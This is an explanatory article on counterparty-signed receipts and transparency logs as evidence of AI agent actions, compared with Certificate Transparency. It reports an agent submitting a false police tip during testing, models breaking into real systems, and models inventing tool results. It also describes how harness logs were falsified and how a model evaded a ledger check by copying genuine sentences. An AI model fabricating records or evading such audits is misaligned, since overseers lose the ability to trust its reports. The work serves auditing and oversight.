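# Counterparty-signed receipts as evidence of AI agent actions

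## What is a counterparty-signed receipt, and who are the parties to it?

A counterparty-signed receipt is a record of an AI agent's action, made by the system that received the agent's request. That system, the counterparty, may be a service, a payment processor or another agent. It records what was requested, what it did in response and when, and signs the record with its own cryptographic key. An AI agent here is software that sends requests to other systems on someone's behalf, for example to book travel, buy parts, change a database or move money. Usually the only detailed account of what the agent did comes from the people who run it.

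Suppose a manufacturer tells its AI purchasing agent to order 40 pumps from a supplier. The supplier's ordering service accepts the agent's order, but three weeks later 60 pumps arrive with an invoice for 60. The manufacturer says its agent ordered 40, while the supplier says it received an order for 60. The agent may have sent the wrong number, the supplier's software may have misread a correct order, or someone on either side may have changed a record afterward. If the supplier's service signed a receipt for 40 when it accepted the order, the supplier will struggle to argue that the order was for 60. Without a signed receipt, each side has only its own records as evidence.

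### The parties and their records

The manufacturer is the *owner*, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. The *operator* runs the agent's software, and may be the manufacturer's own IT department or a vendor that hosts agents for many customers. The supplier is the *counterparty*. A *transparency log*, if the parties use one, is a public record that its keeper can add to but cannot change without detection. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), which proposes receipts of this kind, lists the owner, the agent, the services and the logs as the actors in the system. It treats the operator as a possible adversary who controls the agent's machine, network connection and monitoring tools.

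The owner normally keeps the fewest records, with only its instruction to the agent and, later, a delivery note and an invoice. The operator keeps the most, and can use commercial tools such as Langfuse and LangSmith to collect traces from inside the agent's process, including prompts, reasoning and tool choices. The supplier has its request logs and order database. A transparency log holds nothing about the pumps until someone submits an entry.

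The ordinary records settle little between people who distrust each other. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, calls this a "first-party evidence problem" because, once a dispute begins, the account of what happened usually comes from the party that ran the agent. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, adds that the operator can silently edit its logs and traces. The manufacturer has the same problem with the supplier's database, which the supplier controls.

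### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and always gives the same string for the same file. Most of these designs use SHA-256, which gives 32 bytes. Changing 40 to 60 in the pump order produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A party can therefore commit itself to a document by publishing the hash and keeping the document private. If the contents are easy to guess, though, the hash can reveal them. Anyone who knows the rest of the pump order can hash it with every quantity from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matches. For values like that, Toraman allows a hash that also depends on a secret key.

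A digital signature ties a document to a key. The signer uses a private key, which no one else has, to produce the signature, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. The check covers the document's exact bytes, so two programs that write the same document with its fields in a different sequence would disagree about whether the signature is valid. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) addresses this by having signers sort the field names and strip the spaces before signing.

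The signature does not establish who owns the key. A forger can generate a new key pair, sign a record that names the supplier, and include the new public key, and the signature will verify. Farley therefore forbids verifiers to trust a key merely because it came inside the record. They must get the key from a source the forger does not control, such as a web address that demonstrably belongs to the supplier.

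A signed file can still go missing, and its signer can later produce another one with a different number and an earlier date. Transparency logs exist to make that difficult. The log's operator adds entries only at the end, and combines their hashes into a tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out the construction for logs of web certificates, but it works for any data. Here is a log with four entries, of which the pump receipt is number 3:

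```
             k   (root)
           /   \
          /     \
         g       h
        / \     / \
       a   b   c   d
       |   |   |   |
       1   2   3   4
```

The log's operator hashes the four entries to get a, b, c and d. It hashes a with b to get g, c with d to get h, and g with h to get the root, k, which it signs and publishes together with the size of the log. To show the manufacturer that the pump receipt is in the log, the operator sends an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hashes d and g. The manufacturer hashes its own copy of the receipt to get c, hashes c with d to get h, hashes g with h, and checks the result against the signed root. If anyone had changed the 40 to a 60, c would be different, and so would h and k. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing at most 20 hashes for a million entries. Before hashing, the operator puts a 0 byte in front of each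 entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

The tree also lets outsiders check that the log has only grown. If three more entries bring the total to seven, the new root is the hash of k together with a second hash that covers the three new entries. The operator sends the second hash, and anyone who kept k can confirm that the first four entries are still there, unaltered and in the same order. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof.

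A log operator colluding with the supplier could still keep two trees. It could show the manufacturer a log that contains a receipt for 40 pumps, and show an auditor a log with a receipt for 60 in the same place. Each log would pass every check described so far. The defence is a *witness*, an independent party that remembers the last root it saw from a given log, demands a consistency proof when a new root arrives, and co-signs the new root only if the new tree extends the old one. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, the co-signature means only that the witness verified consistency, not that it checked the contents of the receipts.

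The number of witnesses a verifier should require depends on whether the groups that could co-sign must overlap. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda describes a small log whose users accept a root only if two of three named witnesses have co-signed it, which adds less than a second of delay. Any two pairs drawn from three witnesses share a member, so to maintain two versions of the log, its operator would need at least one witness to sign both. If any three of ten witnesses are enough, two groups need not overlap, and Valsorda then wants the log's monitors to see co-signatures from at least eight. The witnesses' independence matters as much as their number. One of Valsorda's three witnesses belongs to Geomys, the firm that also runs the log, so a dishonest Geomys could pair its own witness with each of the other two in turn and get both versions co-signed.

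A log also needs readers who know how many pumps were wanted. Its operator and witnesses don't know this, and they will process a false receipt as readily as a true one. Valsorda says that transparency logs are useless without monitoring.

### Who holds the signing key

Since 2024 a number of projects have offered signed records of agent actions, nearly all under the name "receipt". Figuera surveyed seven of them alongside Sello, Figuera's own design. Sorted by who holds the signing key, they look like this:

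| Holder of the key | Projects | What the signer is in a position to report about the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, or the platform that runs it | Agent Receipts; Agent Passport System | It sent an order, and this came back |
| A gateway or proxy on the operator's side | ACTA signed receipts (Farley); AgentROA; Pipelock; Attested Intelligence | The order met the operator's rules and went out |
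| The counterparty | Sello | The order arrived, and the supplier's service did this with it |
| Both sides | Signet, from version 0.4 | The agent's side sent this, and the supplier's service answered it |

Six of the eight keep the signing key on the agent's side, so their records are not counterparty receipts. Figuera's scoring is harsher and also gives Signet a "no" for signing by the receiver, which is hard to reconcile with the same paper's description of a server that signs its responses with its own key. Figuera is comparing rivals with Figuera's own protocol, so the descriptions are a better guide than the scores.

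Agent-side records can be useful. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to catch language models that invent tool results. The runtime, the program around the model, makes each tool call itself and attaches a code computed with a secret key the model cannot read, so a model that reports an order it never placed has no valid code to cite. In a test of 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of them with planted errors, the system caught 94.2% of the references to tool calls that had never happened. This helps an owner who trusts the operator but doubts the model. It would not help against the supplier, because the same secret key both makes and checks the code, so anyone who can verify a code could also have forged it.

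Farley's draft records permission instead. A proxy between the agent and its tools checks each call against a policy and signs the result, such as "allow" or "deny". An "allow" for the pump order would show that the buyer's side let the call through, but Farley warns verifiers not to treat it as evidence that the tool ran. For privacy, the draft keeps raw tool arguments out of the record, so the figure 40 could appear only in hashed form. The format does not specify who runs the proxy. If the supplier ran one in front of its own ordering tool, the signature would be the counterparty's, but it would still cover a policy decision rather than a completed sale.

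Toraman's profile goes a little further. The signer is what Toraman calls the governed boundary, the point where the agent's system admits, refuses or dispatches an action. It can record seven verdicts, including EXECUTED. Despite its name, EXECUTED covers actions that the system dispatched or only attempted, whether or not anything downstream accepted them. The operator could hold a valid EXECUTED record for an order of 40 pumps even if the supplier's service never received the order.

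Several of these designs chain their records together. In Sahu's design, the signer includes the hash of the previous record in each new one. If someone removes the pump order from the middle of the chain, the next record no longer matches. Removing the last few records leaves no visible gap, however, and Farley observes that the latest record is usually the one an operator would most like to lose. Sahu also acknowledges that anyone who has the key can re-sign an edited history from any point onward. That may be an acceptable risk for a firm auditing its own machines, perhaps with no network connection. It matters more in the dispute over the pumps, because the signer sits alongside the agent, on one side of the dispute.

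Adding a signature does not necessarily add a party. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, a framework in which the agent signs a record and an enforcement service countersigns it along with its policy decision. The supplier holds neither key. Toraman offers a non-binding scale for this problem. A verifier compares the signer of the outcome with the requester of the action and with its approver, and reports one of five relationships for each: the same key, different keys under one administrator, different roles in one organisation, independent organisations, or unknown. The default is "unknown", and the verifier does not accept a signer's own assurance of independence. Only "independent organisations" satisfies a request for independent evidence. An ordinary pump supplier would qualify, but the operator's gateway would not, however many keys it had.

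The drafts by Farley, Toraman and Sahu are all Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless their authors renew them. An operator can adopt any of the three without asking a supplier for anything, which is probably partly why there are several.

### The other meaning of "receipt"

The same literature also uses "receipt" for something different, a log keeper's signed proof that a statement is in its log. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is the internet standards work on transparency logs for signed statements. Its main standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026), calls the author of a statement the issuer and the keeper of the log a transparency service. The service checks a signed statement against its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns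 a receipt. The IETF, which publishes these standards, defines a receipt more broadly in its standard for the underlying format, as any signed object of a certain type that carries proofs about a log's data structure.

In SCITT's vocabulary, the supplier's signed confirmation of 40 pumps would be a signed statement, and the receipt would be what the log's operator sent back. Toraman, whose draft uses both senses, writes that an Action Receipt is "NOT" a SCITT Receipt. Confusing the two can mislead a buyer. A vendor who advertises a SCITT receipt for every agent action may mean only that the agent's operator wrote its own account of each action and logged it. Birkholz and colleagues also allow the issuer to encrypt a statement, so a transparency service can issue a valid receipt for a statement it cannot read.

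## How much does a record gain when someone other than the agent's side writes it?

Publishing an operator's account of its own agent in a public log does not corroborate it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how badly such an account can mislead and how much a separately written one exposes. They studied the harness, the program that passes messages between a language model and its tools. In every framework they examined, the harness also writes the record of the run.

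### Records with one writer

Dai and colleagues first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but each wrote its own, and the one that added a checksum also computed it. The other thirteen kept no such log. Language models read the code, and two models from different vendors gave the same overall result. Human annotators re-judged a sample of the audit's other findings and agreed with the model on 26 of 33, one short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. No annotator re-judged the main finding, so it rests on the two models' reading of the code.

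A hash chain would not have solved this problem. The researchers added one to aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false records as it worked. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because aider had computed the hashes from the false text.

Harnesses can also omit model replies from the record by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts it for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, it rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs, mostly or entirely without any sign in the record that something was missing. A purchasing agent with this fault could try to place three orders at once, and its record would show only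 the one it sent afterward.

Careful reading does not make up for this. The researchers ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks, took 115 of the resulting records and altered a copy of each in one place, by removing a message, changing one or inventing one. The changes were subtle. A strong model that saw the original and the altered copy side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Three models and a panel of people then judged the records one at a time:

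| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from clean ones, and it noticed about half of the alterations. Gemini caught more of them, but it also flagged two in five clean records. All three models were much better at diagnosis, naming the fault the agent had been trying to fix in 74% to 91% of runs. They also overrated their evidence. When they labeled the passages they relied on, the share they called corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check of who wrote each passage supported. An owner who asks a model to review the agent's log may therefore get a convincing explanation based on a false record.

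### Comparing two records in both directions

The remedy in the study was a second record, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger. A process outside the harness wrote it by logging activity at two points that no harness can avoid. It logged every request and reply on the connection to the model, and every program that started and every file that changed on the machine where the agent worked.

Software then split both records into small units, such as a passage of the agent's text or the output of one tool, and looked up each unit in the other record. A unit found only in the ledger is an omission, and a unit found only in the harness's record is something the harness invented or rewrote. An auditor needs to check in both directions. Suppose the purchasing agent ordered 40 pumps and then another 20, but the operator's record shows the 40 and a cancellation that never happened. Looking up the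 ledger's entries in the operator's record exposes the missing 20, but the auditor finds the false cancellation only by looking up the operator's entries in the ledger.

In their strictest test, the researchers fixed all the matching rules before making any records. They ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5, which produced 84 clean records, and made 66 altered copies. The comparison caught 64 of the altered copies. The reverse check, which looks for inventions and rewrites, flagged none of the clean records. The omission check correctly flagged 15 clean records, all of which were missing tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. To test whether the rules were too loose to flag anything, the researchers also compared clean records with the ledger from a different run, and the check flagged every one.

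The results were messier on an earlier set, for which the researchers had not settled all the rules beforehand. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but at first also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms came from one harmless feature of the records, and only one false alarm remained after the researchers extended their list of exemptions. An auditor should expect to spend some time making similar adjustments for an unfamiliar harness.

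Dai and colleagues then gave a model the rules and asked it to add inventions that the check would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence occurred in the ledger. After they changed one line so that each ledger entry could match only once, the next 50 attempts failed. Anyone who reconciles receipts with an agent's log needs the same rule, or one genuine receipt for 40 pumps could support two claimed orders.

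The gain came from the mechanical comparison. Giving the model readers the ledger along with the record did not make them any better at naming the fault.

### How close the ledger comes to a counterparty

No one acted as the supplier in these experiments. A logging process in the researchers' own sandbox usually wrote the second record, and the design assumes that whoever runs the sandbox is honest. That assumption is reasonable for a firm that trusts itself but not its software. However, the design does not protect an owner from a dishonest operator, who could rewrite both the ledger and the harness's record.

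The company that served the model was the nearest thing to a counterparty. It received and answered each request, and kept its own copy where the operator could not change it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and repeating the comparison with the copies instead gave the same findings. This is good evidence that a record held by another company can be used in place of the operator's ledger. However, it comes from only one provider, and the stored copies are available only as long as the provider keeps them and agrees to hand them over.

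A model provider also sees only part of what an agent does. In the dispute over the pumps, its copies could show that the model asked for an order of 40, but not what reached the supplier. In one of the experiments, the researchers inserted code that changed a failing test result to a passing one before either the model or the record received it. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false result, which misled a model that read the log. The log of programs on the machine held the true exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. This log revealed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and raised no false alarm in 14 control runs.

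An operator could do the same with the pumps, by telling its model that the supplier had confirmed 40 when the supplier had confirmed 60. The provider's copies would then contain a false confirmation. The supplier's service is where the action takes effect, as the program log was in the experiment. The study did not test records made at that point when the action happens on someone else's system. All its tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes, and none involved a purchase or a payment.

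### What a signature adds

A supplier that signs its record cannot credibly disown it later, a property usually called non-repudiation. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, give the classical meaning, that a party cannot later deny sending or receiving a message, and then formally define a version for research results. They want authors to prove that an experiment produced the numbers in a paper, but the formula can be applied to agents' actions without much trouble.

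In their scheme, an observer that the author does not control makes a record, R, of the experiment, and an independent service signs a hash of it. Someone may later present a different record, R\*, with a signature σ\*. The requirement is:

```
Pr[ Verify(R*, σ*) = 1  and  R* ≠ R ]  ≤  ε_sig + ε_hash
```

The left side is the probability that a record passes the signature check but differs from the one the observer made. The right side is the probability of forging a signature plus the probability of finding two records with the same hash. Both of these probabilities are practically zero with current methods, so a record that passes is almost certainly the one the observer made.

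For the pumps, R is what the supplier's service recorded when the order came in, and R\* is what someone produces three weeks later. The formula rules out anyone without the supplier's key having changed 40 to 60 in between. R itself could still be wrong. If the supplier's software misread 40 as 60 when the order arrived, the service would sign 60 and the signature would be valid.

Keita and Homan also require that the author never hold the signing key, and that the key holder have no stake in whether the conference accepts the paper. A supplier meets the first requirement, because the agent's operator does not have its key, but not the second, because it earns more from selling 60 pumps than 40. A receipt stops the supplier from denying what it acknowledged, but the manufacturer can still deny that its agent sent the order unless the agent's side also signed something.

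The formula also doesn't cover records that nobody made. Keita and Homan face this problem in their system, K-Veritas, because an author can run an experiment many times and report only the best result. K-Veritas counts every run under its observer, including failed ones, but it can't count runs that an author carries out elsewhere.

### Why one exception can refute a claim that many receipts cannot establish

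Missing records matter most when someone makes a claim about everything an agent did. A firm may say that its agent never orders more than 50 pumps at a time, or that a person approves every email it sends. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) sets out how to check such a claim. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the parties must fix the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

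Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. A narrower, checkable version of the claim is that, in March 2026, a signed-in person approved every external email with an attachment before the agent sent it, and that the approval named the recipient and the file. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm.

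For one email, all three records agree. The server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery of the same file to the same recipient four seconds later. For an email to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, and the gateway shows that the email went out. The server's log is complete for the period but contains no approval. That email alone contradicts the claim about the whole of March. For another email, the server's log is lost, so the verdict is "undecidable". An approval may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake.

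The last piece of evidence is a signed, hash-chained agent log that passes verification and lists three emails with attachments. The gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's record shows an auditor an email they would otherwise have had no reason to suspect existed, but not who sent it.

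The example rests on a short proof. Zhao and colleagues imagine two possible histories of the month that leave exactly the same records, with the claim true in the first and false in the second. A decision rule based only on those records must give the same verdict in both. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the first history and "supported" would be wrong in the second, so a rule that never errs must return "undecidable".

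The coverage condition follows: a reliable rule can answer "supported" only if any further violation would change a record that the agent's side does not write. Suppose the records are consistent with the claim, but the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any such record. If its side left that violation out of its own log, the records would be the same and the claim would be false, so a rule that answered "supported" would be wrong. More signatures on the agent's log do not help, because its operator never signed a record of the missing action.

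The same logic applies to receipts. One genuine receipt for 60 pumps refutes the claim that the agent never orders more than 50. A thousand receipts for 50 or fewer do not prove it, because the agent may have placed a larger order with a supplier that issued no receipt, or whose receipt nobody has produced. To support the claim, the manufacturer would need records from a point that every order must pass through, such as a gateway or the only account the agent can pay from. Even a refutation can require more than a receipt. The receipt shows how many pumps were ordered but not whether anyone approved the order, so an auditor needs a complete log of approvals to prove that nobody did.

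All this assumes that the independent writer accurately records what passes through it and is beyond the control of the agent's side. The model behind the proof also assumes that the agent's side may leave actions out but never invents them. If the supplier's service sometimes records 40 as 60, a receipt for 60 is consistent with the agent having ordered either amount, and by the same proof the verdict is "undecidable" again.

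The assumption is easier to accept in the email example than in the pump dispute. A mail gateway gains nothing from a false entry. The email to the press address also appears in the agent's own log, and a team has little reason to invent evidence against itself. A supplier may have faulty software and also a motive to lie. Its receipt is strongest when it goes against the supplier's interest, as when the supplier demands payment for 60 pumps and the manufacturer produces the supplier's receipt for 40.

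The mail gateway and the authorisation server are less independent than a supplier in another respect, because other teams at the same firm run them. On Toraman's scale they would count as different roles in one organisation, which falls short of independent evidence. Neither a supplier nor these internal systems can give an auditor a record written by someone who is both outside the firm and indifferent to the result. Zhao and colleagues did not run an agent for the example or test the method in a real audit.

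### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 an AI agent sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and both sides kept a record of it. Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases. It submitted a tip saying that it might have information and recalled "someone matching the description", although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

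Anthropic was both owner and operator here, and the police website was the counterparty. Anthropic's test logs contained the run. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's tip records contained the submission, marked as spam, and that the site never forwarded it to the police. Neither organisation noticed for ten weeks. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip in its own logs to 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police looked for the tip and found it only after Anthropic told them, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

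An operator can have a complete record of what its agent did and still not know what is in it. Fortune's account does not say what kind of search turned up the tip, but a search Anthropic ran for a different set of incidents gives an idea of the scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a further incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

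Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, says that the cases identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact. That qualification is appropriate because a search of the company's own logs can show that an incident happened, but it cannot rule out others it missed. The report names none of the organisations involved and gives less detail than usual, partly at their request. Fortune does not say whether the police record identified the sender or whether the site sent any acknowledgement.

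If the site had signed a receipt and returned it to the agent, the receipt would have proved the text and time of the tip, which neither Anthropic nor the police disputes. It could not have shown that the tip was false, because the site could confirm only that a tip had arrived. It would also have gone into Anthropic's test logs, alongside the run that nobody noticed until September. A receipt would have been more useful if Anthropic had lost its logs or denied the submission, but only if it recorded something that tied the tip to Anthropic. Otherwise the police, like the auditor with the fourth email, would have known that somebody had sent the tip but not who.

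A receipt might have shortened the ten weeks if it had gone to a log that Anthropic could search for its own agents. Comparing a list of receipts with a list of permitted actions takes much less work than reading millions of transcripts. But the agent would have had to identify itself on a form meant for the public. The police would also have had to publish at least a hash of each homicide tip they received, and a tip line that depends on people trusting its secrecy has good reason to refuse.

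## How close is the comparison with Certificate Transparency's signed timestamps?

Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, also had reasons to keep their records out of public logs. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (Scheitle et al., 2018) lists the main ones as privacy, business protection and security. When the first specification for the logs came out in 2013, the logs held few certificates, mainly from Google and GoDaddy. By late 2018, Chrome was rejecting new certificates that lacked signed timestamps from logs, and nearly all the connections that needed timestamps had them. A receipt system could use the same kind of log and timestamp, but it would struggle to find an enforcer like the browser, which receives every certificate before its user relies on it.

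### How a certificate gets its timestamp

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers usually accept a certificate for any site from any authority they trust, so one bad authority endangers every site. In 2011 a widely trusted authority improperly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it against internet users in Iran, as Stark, Sleevi and colleagues recount in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*

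Certificate Transparency gives site owners a way to find such certificates. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the original procedure. In its most common form it works like this:

1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to one or more logs. The draft contains a marker that makes browsers reject it, so nobody can use it in place of the final certificate.
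2. Each log checks that the draft comes from an authority it recognises, and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The SCT is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay, which is conventionally 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
4. The website sends the certificate to every browser that connects. The browser takes the SCTs out again to recover the text that the logs signed, and checks each signature with a public key from its own list of approved logs.
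5. Before the delay runs out, each log adds the certificate to its tree.

A browser may reach step 4 before the log reaches step 5, so a bad certificate can be in use for up to a day before the site's owner can find it.

An SCT has five parts. This one belongs to an entry in Sabre 2025h1, a log that the certificate authority Sectigo runs:

```
version      v1
log ID       SHA-256 hash of the log's public key
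timestamp    1729425110336  (20 October 2024, 11:51:50 UTC)
extensions   empty in the original design
signature    covers the version, timestamp, extensions and certificate
```

The signature covers the certificate, so nobody can move the SCT to a different certificate. Each log declares the deadline separately, not in the SCT.

Anyone who holds a certificate and its SCT can detect a log's failure to include the certificate by the deadline. They take a root that the log signed after the deadline and request an inclusion proof. If the log cannot supply one, they can download all the entries under that root, check that these hash to it, and confirm that the certificate is missing. The log has then signed both a promise to include the certificate and a later tree without it, and its operator cannot disown either signature. A log that stops responding leaves less evidence, but Chrome requires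 logs to be available 99% of the time (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*), so an operator cannot use an outage as an excuse for long.

Signed timestamps can also expose a log that is merely late. For the Sabre entry above, the signed root for a tree of that size was timestamped 15:48 on 21 October, almost 28 hours after the SCT. Ayer (2024) reported this in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation* before Sectigo had noticed the problem. Sectigo stopped taking submissions that day and cleared the backlog within two days.

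### How browsers made logging compulsory

Google started with a mild penalty. In early 2015, Chrome stopped showing the owner's legal name beside the address of sites whose "extended validation" certificates, which involve extra identity checks, lacked SCTs. Google had announced the plan in September 2013, but Stark and colleagues found that most authorities did not begin embedding SCTs until the month before the deadline. In 2016, Chrome began requiring SCTs for new certificates from Symantec, which had improperly issued some certificates. That October, Google announced that the rule would cover every authority a year later, but Scheitle and colleagues found that authorities' use of SCTs "remained relatively weak".

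Chrome's general rule applied to certificates issued after 30 April 2018 (Google Chrome, *Certificate Transparency*), and in late July Chrome began blocking sites that broke it. In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of Chrome's encrypted connections met the policy. By the start of September, the rule covered 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. Apple set its cut-off at 15 October 2018 (Spann and Basile, *Apple Program Updates*, 2018). Firefox began enforcing Certificate Transparency on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, 2025) and later on Android (Mozilla, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4*, 2026).

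No rule formally obliges authorities to log certificates. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* attributes the near-universal logging to Chrome's market share. Stark and colleagues add that a fairly small number of authorities could do the work for most of the web, while site owners had to do nothing. Users could still bypass Chrome's warnings about missing SCTs, and in one week of September 2018 they clicked past 49% of them, compared with 28% of certificate warnings in general.

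Logs have also had to meet the browsers' demands. In March 2025 three logs run by DigiCert, another authority, fell behind because new entries were arriving more than twice as fast as before and the databases were too small. Google told DigiCert about the missed deadlines on 17 March. DigiCert's operations team investigated the next day and reported no major problem. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, later acknowledged that the logs had missed their deadlines "by several days" and that staff had not acted on automatic alerts.

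Chrome's auditing system checks whether the logs contain the certificates they promised to include, and it kept finding SCTs for certificates that were missing. Google therefore retired two of the logs on 14 April, as DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*. The third log had dropped some submissions altogether, and *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) gives the following day as its retirement date. Sites with SCTs embedded in their certificates did not have to act because, as *How CT Logs Fail* explains, a certificate needs SCTs from at least two logs, but only one of those logs must still have the browser's approval.

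### Comparing a receipt with an SCT

A receipt and an SCT are both timestamped signatures over a record, but their signers have different roles. The log takes no part in the dealings between a certificate authority and a website. Its SCT records when it received a certificate, and Laurie and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee the authority was right to issue it. The supplier took part in the pump sale, and its receipt is a statement about that sale. The receipt is therefore closer to the certificate, which is also a statement by a party answerable for its contents.

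The equivalent of an SCT would be a log's signature over the supplier's receipt. The manufacturer would learn nothing more about the pumps from it, but the log would give the receipt a time that the supplier could not backdate.

Some certificate authorities, including DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt, also run logs. In 2018, Chrome required signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from at least one log run by Google and at least one run by someone else, so an attacker hiding a certificate needed the help of two operators. A manufacturer would want a similar rule if its supplier also ran the log that dated the receipts.

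Certificates are also much easier to check, because a website shows the same one to every visitor throughout its life, and any visit can lead to a comparison with the log. Chrome's auditing system could expose DigiCert's omissions because it had SCTs to look up. The supplier, by contrast, sends its receipt once, to one agent. If a dishonest operator discards it and the log never receives a copy, the owner has no signature to prove that anything is missing.

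Certificate Transparency also depends on the logs' contents being public. Symantec once let customers strip full domain names from what it sent to the logs, and several large sites selected this option by accident. In the autumn of 2016, Chrome rejected the resulting SCTs and showed visitors to those sites a warning. Google's *Certificate Transparency* defends full disclosure, arguing that attackers and untrustworthy authorities could use hidden fields to conceal dangerous certificates. Few buyers would accept the same rule for their orders. But if a log holds only hashes or encrypted receipts, outsiders can confirm that it is consistent but can't spot a suspicious order.

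The browser also has an advantage in timing, because it receives the certificate before it sends a password or anything else of value and can break off the connection. The purchasing agent gets its receipt after the supplier has accepted the order, so rejecting a faulty receipt will not cancel the order. For some purchases, the agent could reserve the goods first and pay only once it had a valid receipt for the reservation. This would not work for an email or the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which have no second step to withhold.

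A browser also acts for the person the rule protects, but the software best placed to insist on a receipt is the agent whose conduct is in question. An agent exceeding its instructions, or an operator wanting to hide something, would have no reason to ask for one.

### Who would watch for unknown actions

On the web, Laurie and colleagues rely on domain owners and other interested parties to look for bad certificates. A domain owner can manage this because it knows which certificates it ordered and can search for certificates by name. Any certificate that could fool its visitors has to cover its domain, so the search will find it.

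An unauthorised order may contain nothing the owner would think to search for. Figuera's protocol, Sello, lets an owner find receipts by searching for a hash of the access token its agent presented. If the agent placed the order through some other account, the search would miss it. The manufacturer would also need a reliable list of what it had authorised, to compare with the receipts it found. Such a list is easy to keep for a few large orders but difficult for an agent that takes thousands of small steps under a general instruction.

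The supplier's position is more like the domain owner's. It knows which receipts its service has signed and can watch the log for others that carry its signature. An unfamiliar receipt would suggest that somebody had stolen its key. The supplier has good reason to look, since it could be held to the contents of such a receipt.

### A receipt with a deadline

The closest agent equivalent to Certificate Transparency would be a receipt that includes a promise to record it in a named log by a stated time, followed by an inclusion proof. Suppose the supplier accepts the pump order at 10:00 on Monday. Its service returns a signed receipt for 40 pumps, which names the log and gives a deadline of 10:00 on Tuesday. After the deadline, the manufacturer requests an inclusion proof from the log against a newly signed root. If none exists, the receipt and a full copy of the log's entries prove that someone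 broke the promise.

A signed certificate timestamp (SCT) is a log's promise about its own tree, so a missing entry is the log's fault. The supplier's promise depends on a separate log, so a missing entry does not prove who is at fault. The supplier can say it submitted the receipt on time, but it would need an SCT from the log to support that.

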